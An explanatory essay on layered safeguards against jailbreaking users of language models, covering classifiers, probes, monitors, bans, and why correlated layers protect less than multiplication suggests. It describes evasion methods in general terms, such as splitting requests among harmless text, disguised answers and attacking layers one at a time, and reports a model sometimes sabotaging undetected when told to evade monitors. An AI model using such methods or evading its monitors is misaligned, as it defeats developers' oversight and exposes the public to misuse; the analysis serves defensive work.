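# The limits of defence in depth against adversarial users of language models

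## Adversarial users and the layers that guard a language model

Defence in depth is the use of several imperfect safeguards, called layers, so that an attacker must get past all of them. Companies that offer the public large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use layers to keep the models from helping with dangerous work, above all cyberattacks and the making of chemical or biological weapons. A model that can find bugs in a program or explain how a disease spreads is useful to millions of people, but a few of them will want to use the same abilities for harm. So far no single safeguard has stopped all of these users.

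Adversarial users are people who deliberately try to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The term leaves out the much larger number who run into a refusal during ordinary work. It also leaves out third parties who attack a user through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Definitions differ a little on whether it has to work. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as any input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft defines it by its result, as something that causes the safeguards to fail. Anyone counting jailbreaks has to choose between these definitions, because a failed attempt counts under the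 first but not the second. Microsoft's definition is the one to use for judging how well layers of defence protect a model.

In a jailbreak, the user finds wording that gets the model to give an answer the developer wanted to withhold, but does not break into the company's computers or alter the model. How serious this is depends on how much withheld material the wording can get from the model.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Someone with a narrow jailbreak might get a model to analyse one type of software flaw, but need a new trick when the model refuses to help with the next step of an attack. With a universal jailbreak, they could use the same method for both requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable systems, Claude's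 developer Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying kind and rates harmful narrow ones as typically low to moderate in severity. Anthropic explains in a companion post that when causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

Organisations draw the line between narrow and universal jailbreaks in different places. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, published a rating scheme in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*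 reports that the scheme gives a jailbreak the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A jailbreak that worked in only two such categories would get the Forum's top score for scope but could fall well short of FAR.AI's threshold. A claim that a model has "no known universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

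### Who the adversarial users are

Adversarial users differ in skill, time and money, and it helps to keep three of them in mind.

A curious amateur with one evening, no budget and the results of a web search can sometimes jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

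The skilled individual has weeks or months to spend and perhaps some savings. They understand how models respond to unusual input, can build an unpublished method of attack, and change it when the developer changes the defence. Security researchers call someone who works this way an adaptive attacker.

An organised group, whether a criminal enterprise or a state agency, can pay salaries and run automated searches on a scale that no hobbyist could afford. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for ease of discovery covers roughly this whole range. It runs from techniques that anyone can look up to those that require expensive model usage, privileged access or specialised infrastructure.

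An adversarial user's skill includes expertise in the harmful field and expertise in handling language models. Anthropic scores these separately, and a user may have one without the other, such as a gifted jailbreaker who knows no chemistry. A jailbreaker's lack of field expertise protects the public more than one might expect. If a jailbroken model produces a mixture of sound and useless answers, only someone who already knows the field can sort them, and Anthropic lowers its severity score in that case. An amateur could therefore get past every layer and still be unable to use the answers. An organised group, however, can hire both kinds of expert.

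These differences in skill are less stable than they look, because people share methods. A jailbreak that took a skilled individual three months to develop takes an amateur a minute to copy once somebody posts it. The difficulty of finding a method therefore differs from the difficulty of using it, and both Anthropic's draft and the Forum's scheme score the two separately.

### The path of a request

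Suppose a user asks a hosted model to search a piece of server software for flaws that an intruder could exploit. The request is dual use, meaning that the help would serve both defenders and attackers, and it might come from either the engineer who maintains the software or an attacker. Products differ in which safeguards they have and when each one runs, but in a fully layered system the request goes through five stages.

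1. The account check links the request to a customer and determines which models that customer may use, on the basis of whatever the company knows about the person, which may be very little.
2. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, scores the request for signs of harm and can stop it before the main model responds.
3. If the request gets through, the main model may still decline it, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain kinds of request.
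4. An output classifier scores the answer and can block it if it looks harmful, even where the question looked innocent.
5. Afterwards, human reviewers and automated tools search the stored logs for jailbreaks and for patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal.

The weakness of the account check became public in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A company that cannot establish a user's nationality is unlikely to establish the user's intentions, which are what distinguish an engineer from an attacker when either makes the server-software request.

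When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of refusing outright. This fallback lets legitimate users still get a response while keeping the strongest capabilities away from attackers.

The account check, the two classifiers and the refusal training can all prevent the model from giving forbidden help. The review of logs comes later, when the user may already have the answer, but it can reveal the user's method, so that the developer can fix the gap, and identify the account, so that the company can close it.

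### Where defence in depth comes from

Defence in depth is originally a military term. A commander who expects the front line to break places more lines behind it, so that attackers who get through the first are slower and weaker when they reach the next. Nuclear engineers borrowed the term and the reasoning. Fire-protection rules for nuclear plants, for example, require operators to prevent fires, to detect and put out any that start, and to be able to shut the reactor down safely whatever happens. Designers plan each measure on the assumption that the previous one has failed.

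James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the idea its best-known form. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examined disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argued that each had several causes, all of them necessary but none sufficient on its own to breach the defences. Reason drew the parts of an organisation, including its defences, as planes one behind another. Harm got through when a "trajectory of opportunity" opened across all the layers. The model grew out of his collaboration with a nuclear engineer, John Wreathall. *From theory to practice* traces Wreathall's part in it.

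In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, because harm gets through only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

The Swiss cheese model offers two ways to make a system safer, plugging a hole and adding a slice. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew the model well. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. Developers of language models do both, retraining a classifier after somebody finds a new jailbreak and putting further checks behind it. Only about one in six of Perneger's respondents recognised that a slice can also limit the damage after an error, which is the role of log review. Reason himself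 warned that elaborate layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it.

Reason's model needs one large correction before it fits adversarial users, because attackers, unlike accidents, search for the holes in the layers. Perneger observes that the model emphasises randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". In the 1990 paper, Reason could call the chance that one isolated act would penetrate every layer of a well-protected system "vanishingly small", because such an act happens once and is not aimed at the holes. An adversarial user whose request fails rewords it and sends it again.

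An attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through every layer is of little concern if it happens only once. If a user makes a thousand independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and this figure is too low when the attacker learns about the defence from failures. According to Kumari, Microsoft also points out that a model's output is not fully predictable, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when the user repeats or modifies it. But a defender can detect repeated attempts in the logs, unlike a one-off accident, and a company that notices them can close the account long before the last one.

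### What "fully secure" would mean

A language model would be fully secure if no feasible input produced forbidden help. An input is feasible if somebody could find and send it with realistic time and money. The definition covers only feasible inputs because even the best encryption in everyday use is not absolutely secure, since a lucky guess could find the key. Users of encryption want a key that nobody can find before the sun burns out. The definition must also require the model to answer legitimate users, because a model that refused everything would be secure but useless.

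Cryptographers can come close to a guarantee of this sort. For some encryption schemes, they have proved that an efficient method of breaking the scheme would also provide an efficient method of solving a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. They then assume that nobody can solve that problem efficiently. The assumption might be false (a large enough quantum computer would factor such numbers efficiently), and a programmer can implement a sound scheme badly. But the assumption is explicit, mathematicians have tried to disprove it for decades, and while it holds, the proof covers every attack of the specified kind, including those nobody has invented yet.

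No similar proof of security exists for a deployed language model. It would need an exact definition of forbidden help, which depends on meaning and context and which no one has managed to express mathematically. Developers therefore hire people for red-teaming, which is authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. A successful attack shows that the model is not fully secure, but failed attacks show only that those testers did not succeed with their methods and budget. When the nonprofit FAR.AI searched two leading models and found no universal jailbreak, it rightly reported the result as a cost of more than $14,200 to find one.

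Few people in the field expect guarantees to replace tests soon. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks, and compares the situation to ordinary software, which is never free of vulnerabilities either, though developers find and patch those more easily. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who has spent much of his career breaking such defences, is blunter about the wider study of attacks on machine-learning systems. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the US policy group ARI, quotes him as saying that researchers "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Both statements are judgements based on long experience of failure, not proofs of impossibility, and Anthropic sells the kind of model it is assessing.

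If that judgement is right, protection is a matter of degree. ARI describes the aim of security as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that most adversaries either avoid them or fail. But the same defence protects better against some adversaries than others. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000, it is beyond nearly every curious amateur, but an organised group could easily afford it.

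## What each layer catches and what it misses

How much effort it takes to get past a layered defence depends on what information each layer has and when it acts. A model trained to refuse can base its decision only on the conversation. A classifier uses the text of a request or an answer, and sometimes signals inside the model. Log reviewers act last, but they can look at an account's whole history if the company has kept it.

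### Refusal training

Late in training, after a model has learned to produce language from an enormous body of text, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. They give it examples of these requests with the responses they want, and adjust it until it responds that way on its own. The model then tends to decline whatever resembles the examples, rather than following a list of banned topics. It can therefore refuse harmful requests that nobody anticipated, but it can also miss ones that look different enough from the examples.

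The best-known account of these failures is *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can frame a request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model's general training teaches it many languages, formats and styles that the refusal examples barely cover, so it may understand and answer a harmful request written in one of them.

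Wei and colleagues tested this on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and another 317 that they had not looked at while designing their attacks. Attacks based on the two ideas got on-topic answers to more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the result measures how often the models failed to refuse but gives little indication of how much an attacker would have gained.

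They also argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model of any size to do, and a bigger model understands even more kinds of input that the refusal examples leave out. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their explanation has held up reasonably well but is not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a hypothesis, while *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation.

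Refusal training has improved a lot since 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable public model, gives results for the model without its other safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology and 91.5% of those about cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra cannot simply have learned to recognise the attacks it trained on.

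About one in twelve cybersecurity prompts, all fixed in advance, got past Astra. OpenAI also ran a harder test in which adaptive attackers had several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

### Building a classifier from written rules

A classifier performs only one task, and its developer can retrain it without touching the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic builds its classifiers, starting from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sort content into permitted and forbidden categories. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Developers need the permitted categories too, because a filter trained only on forbidden ones would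 tend to flag all chemistry.

The researchers then had a language model without safety training write requests and answers in every category. To add variety, they translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had another automated system invent new attacks, and they added harmless material from contractors so that the filters' training data would include plenty of ordinary text.

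They used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has the harder task, because people expect to see a chatbot's answer as it is being written. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, it produces a new score that estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a set threshold, the answer stops.

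This method makes the filters fairly quick to update. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain. But the rules also limit what the filters can catch, so a classifier whose rules cover only chemical weapons isn't trained to detect cyberattacks.

### The first version under attack

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways, and it is easy to mix up the results.

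Human red-teamers attacked an early prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers' best estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, and the "more than 3,000 hours" in their headline is the cautious end of the range.

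None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reached that level of detail on more than six questions. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but only because a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, Claude.ai, which is far too much for a commercial product.

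The second version was usable. It guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated jailbreaks of kinds they had left out of its training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. But this version had been tested only with automated attacks, and the earlier version that people had failed to break was too strict to sell.

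In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. An input classifier brought the rate down to 2%, and both classifiers together brought it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many red-teamers had reworded the questions until they were barely harmful, so the experiment probably understates how dangerous an unguarded model is. But it suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection in early 2025.

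The usable version did worse under attack. Anthropic says a bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak, presumably in the public challenge that followed the paper, since the paper's own programme had found none. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red-teaming of a first-generation system uncovered 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. Four of these were jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They took an average of 27 hours to find, which a skilled individual can easily spare.

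### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues traced the successful attacks to two gaps. In some attacks, the attacker split a forbidden request into pieces and hid them among harmless material, and the input classifier, which checked only the request, missed it. In others, the model gave a disguised answer that looked harmless to the output classifier, which checked the answer without the request.

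The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request while the model is still writing. This cut the rate of serious weaknesses by more than half but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a filter that sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The filter can flag many harmless requests without users noticing, because a flag at this stage only triggers a second check.

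In the final design, the cheap filter is an activation probe, a detector that reads the model's internal signals instead of its text. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

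Here a is the activations, w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

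The probe is trained on exchanges that each carry a single label, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If two answers start identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of one half for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore changed the training to give most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not be enough to block an answer.

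A probe partly meets the demand by Wei and colleagues for safeguards as sophisticated as the model. A disguised request is useful to an attacker only if the main model can decode it, and the decoding may leave traces in the activations that the probe reads. Anthropic says that these internal signals are much harder to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible, but the researchers compared the probe with other classifiers on recorded attacks, which cannot adapt to a new defence. The comparison did show that the probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did. The final system therefore combines the probe with a separate classifier for suspicious exchanges, weighting the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

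Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, in a shadow deployment that scored the traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% more computation. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company rolled out its current filters earlier in 2026.

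The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared performed as follows.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

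Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which it gets by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third against the first-generation system in the table, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is that it takes little compute.

The red-teaming result is good, but it rests on very few events. In an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the new system were no better than the first generation, they would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in that many queries, and would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming discoveries are independent. The weakness they found must have unlocked six or seven of the eight target questions, and seven would pass FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold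 for a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. They also report that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

The researchers also worry about how much ability a model keeps when an attacker makes it disguise its work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one kind of attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker gains less than it seems if the attack weakens the model that much. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that weakens it less.

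### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also screens every conversation with a lightweight filter and sends some for a closer look, but its filter checks the topic, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm. If the conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out where the answer falls in a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The topic filter does not have to judge whether a request is harmful, so an attacker has to hide the subject altogether to get past it. However, the filter also sends harmless conversations on these subjects, such as a biology student's homework, to the second model.

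With GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which work much like Anthropic's probe. When they detect internal signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI reserves this method for higher-risk uses and has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models.

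SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in six still got some sort of answer, though SecureBio had noted when assessing Sol that the risk of such answers varies widely.

Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which checks whether the model is doing things the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or moving private data. It reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and can pause or end the conversation. It offers only limited protection against adversarial users, because a model that carries out a malicious request is doing what the user asked.

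OpenAI lists several gaps in this monitor. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It does not cover one of Astra's developer interfaces, and on another it cannot link certain requests or pause them automatically. It also depends partly on the chain of thought accurately reflecting what the model is doing. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors.

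### Review after the answer

Most of these safeguards judge one conversation at a time. In its analysis of cyber threats, OpenAI assumes that a user may combine individually permissible steps into something harmful, spreading them across sessions, accounts and products. It therefore has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review of its past conversations and, in some cases, a human review. In cybersecurity, one warning sign is repeated attempts to link several exploits. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, ask the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or suspend or ban the account. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting, learned in training, that refuses most dual-use cyber requests in the user's later conversations.

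The delay matters most when a single answer is enough to do harm, because banning the user afterwards doesn't undo the answer. OpenAI defends relying partly on bans by arguing that serious misuse usually takes longer. It says someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with things that went wrong, and each further request is another chance to catch them.

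Sharma and colleagues make a similar point with a simple model of a multi-step task. They assume that a jailbreaker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time, which was the best any of their red-teamers achieved. Over ten steps, the chance of getting full detail every time would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can do better because they can retry a failed step or find the missing information elsewhere. The calculation also treats every step as equally hard, whereas in the red-teaming more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. It is a reasonable argument that long projects are harder to complete than single requests, but the 0.6% figure is not a reliable estimate.

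A user whose account is banned may open another. A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models may send the requests of thousands of people through one account, and a ban would then cut off all of them. OpenAI can act against one person instead, but only if the company attaches an identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it flags are doing useful defensive work.

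Reviewers also need stored conversations to examine, but some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI promises not to store the content of their requests and the model's answers. These agreements protect confidential work, such as a hospital's records or a company's unreleased code, but they also leave investigators with much less evidence if someone misuses the account. For these customers, OpenAI has to rely more on safeguards that act during the conversation.

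## Why added layers do not multiply protection

Suppose a model has three layers of defence and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second layer misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, and the third misses a tenth of those that get past the second. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attacks. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce that to 0.01%. Under this assumption, a developer could reach almost any level of security by adding enough mediocre filters.

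*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same multiplication and observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other attack to beat the next.

### A small shared weakness

Now let 2% of attacks defeat all three layers for the same reason, perhaps a disguise that none of them recognises. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing any one of them gives the same result as before. To keep that average, each layer must miss about 8.2% of the other 98% of attacks. If the layers fail independently on those, the joint miss rate is

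0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the optimistic estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the shared 2%, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.004%.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.4 between the layers' failures raises this joint miss rate to 4.6%.

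Correlations of about that size do occur. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had language models judge 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safe system should block. Two judges from Anthropic's Claude family each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of the 560 would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.43.

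Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. By this measure, the two Claude judges were worth about 1.3 independent layers. Under Yang's stricter count, which treats a case that a judge passes to a human as a miss, all four judges in the main test were worth only about 1.65. The three layers in the example above would be worth about 1.7. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker and covered agents' actions instead of jailbreaks, so the exact values may not apply to a chatbot's defences.

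### Why layers fail together

Two classifiers may have been trained on similar data. If both were trained on the same published jailbreaks, a kind of attack missing from one training set is probably missing from the other. They may also share a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further for a particular job. If the base model processes some language or format poorly, every classifier built on it will probably have the same weakness.

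Layers can also rely on the same definition of harm. Anthropic's first input and output classifiers learned from the same written rules, so both could miss a dangerous topic that the rules left out.

Giving the work to separate teams does not remove the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson of programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other work the paper cites found that models'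 errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so better classifiers may not be more varied.

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to isolate this effect by attacking two small, older open models behind seven safeguards. With the one strong safeguard left out, differences between requests accounted for about 71% of the association between the safeguards' failures on one model and 34% on the other. For the judges in the agent test, Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to such differences, depending on the method. It is unclear from either study how much of the rest comes from training data, base models or definitions of harm. This matters to developers because retraining a classifier on different data may do little about requests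 that are hard for every classifier.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the layers as a complete system. Without the strong safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks on the first model. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, and separate tests had suggested that all six together would let through 47%. The extra layers therefore helped, but less than half as much as those tests had suggested. None of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger layer alone. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, for which the percentages would surely differ. But an attacker faces the complete system, so a developer needs to test it as well as the separate layers.

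### Repeated tries

A miss rate describes one try, and attackers can usually make many. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs 693 tries for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 1,000 tries give a 63% chance. With the shared weakness, the chance per try is 2.05%, and 34 tries are enough for better than even odds.

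Tries are often not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the chance that repeated tries succeed. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending it a blocked prompt again achieves nothing. Requests also differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose that nine in ten forbidden requests can never succeed and the tenth has a 1% chance on each try. The average chance per try is 0.1%, but a thousand tries at one randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time.

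*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but average success across many tasks of unequal difficulty often improves much more slowly, following a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models jailbreaks in the same way, giving each harmful request its own success rate. After many attempts, how fast the risk still grows depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero.

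The simple formula can therefore overstate the success of blind repetition. But it understates the danger from an adaptive attacker, who drops hopeless requests and learns from each failure, so p rises from one try to the next.

### When costs add instead of multiplying

Learning from failures helps an attacker most when they can work on one layer at a time. Suppose that each of three independent layers lets through one try in a thousand. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded has to get past all three at once, which takes a billion tries on average (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). If the attacker can test each layer separately, they need an average of about 1,000 tries per layer, or 3,000 in total. Adding a fourth such layer would raise the first average to a trillion tries, but the second to only about 4,000.

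Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of a thousand positions each has a billion combinations, but if every dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief can solve the dials one by one.

For the attacker's effort to add like this, the attacker must be able to tell which layer stopped a failed attempt. Whatever got past one layer must also keep working after the attacker changes the attempt to get past the next. A change that gets past one layer may cause another to block the attempt, so the total effort will often lie between the sum and the product.

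In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a study by FAR.AI with the UK government's AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report attacks on a layered defence they built themselves. Conventional attacks had 0% success, but an attack aimed at the layers in turn succeeded 71% of the time. That attack assumes that attackers know which layer blocked them. To hide this information, the researchers recommend that a system refuse in the same format and after the same delay whichever layer is responsible. They also advise developers to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, because attackers could practise on a public copy without risking an account, and to test the whole system against attacks designed for several layers.

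The advice about refusals is hard to follow completely. When Anthropic's system notifies a user that it has sent a blocked request to an older model, a legitimate user learns why the answer may be weaker, but an attacker learns that a classifier intervened. An attacker can also tell that an output classifier intervened when it stops an answer halfway through. The developer could withhold every answer until the check is complete, but then all users would have to wait.

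### What layers do achieve

Correlated layers can still be useful. Yang's two Claude judges were far from independent, but together they missed 5.2% of the dangerous actions, about half the 10.5% that each missed alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique guarantees a sufficiently high level of safety, so a developer who needs that level has to combine several.

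Most jailbreak research had tested models without the filters that companies put around them. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the full path from input check to output check. They ran ten published jailbreak techniques against seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

Nearly every jailbreak technique could be detected by at least one filter. With the two strongest filters, PromptGuard and OpenAI's o3 model, fewer than 5% of attacks got past both checks in most tests. Even techniques that succeeded more than 90% of the time on some unguarded models were easy for filters to recognise. The researchers concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

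PromptGuard's score is worthless as evidence, though, because the filter also flagged every harmless request. The result for o3 is more informative, since it flagged only 14% of them. These were unusually hard cases, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so o3 would probably flag less of everyday traffic. LlamaGuard, a smaller filter from Meta, flagged 6% of the harmless requests but let more jailbreaks through. It also matters that most of these jailbreak techniques were not designed to beat filters.

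In both the FAR.AI study and this one, conventional attacks mostly fail against a layered system. This is a substantial benefit, because a curious amateur who copies a known technique will probably fail. The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly on attackers who have studied the layers.

### Limiting the number of tries

Bans can make attacks take more accounts and time without detecting a larger share of them. Suppose a developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, and an attacker needs a day to obtain a new one. The 3,000 tries in the earlier example would then take 150 accounts and about five months. For an attacker with a single account, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds at p = 0.1% is only 2%. With the shared weakness, that chance is 34%, so a ban can't make up for a high miss rate.

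*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could count this protection. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's hypothetical developer measures safeguards by how long an attacker takes to get past them. During the main test, the developer lets red-teamers keep their accounts, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account.

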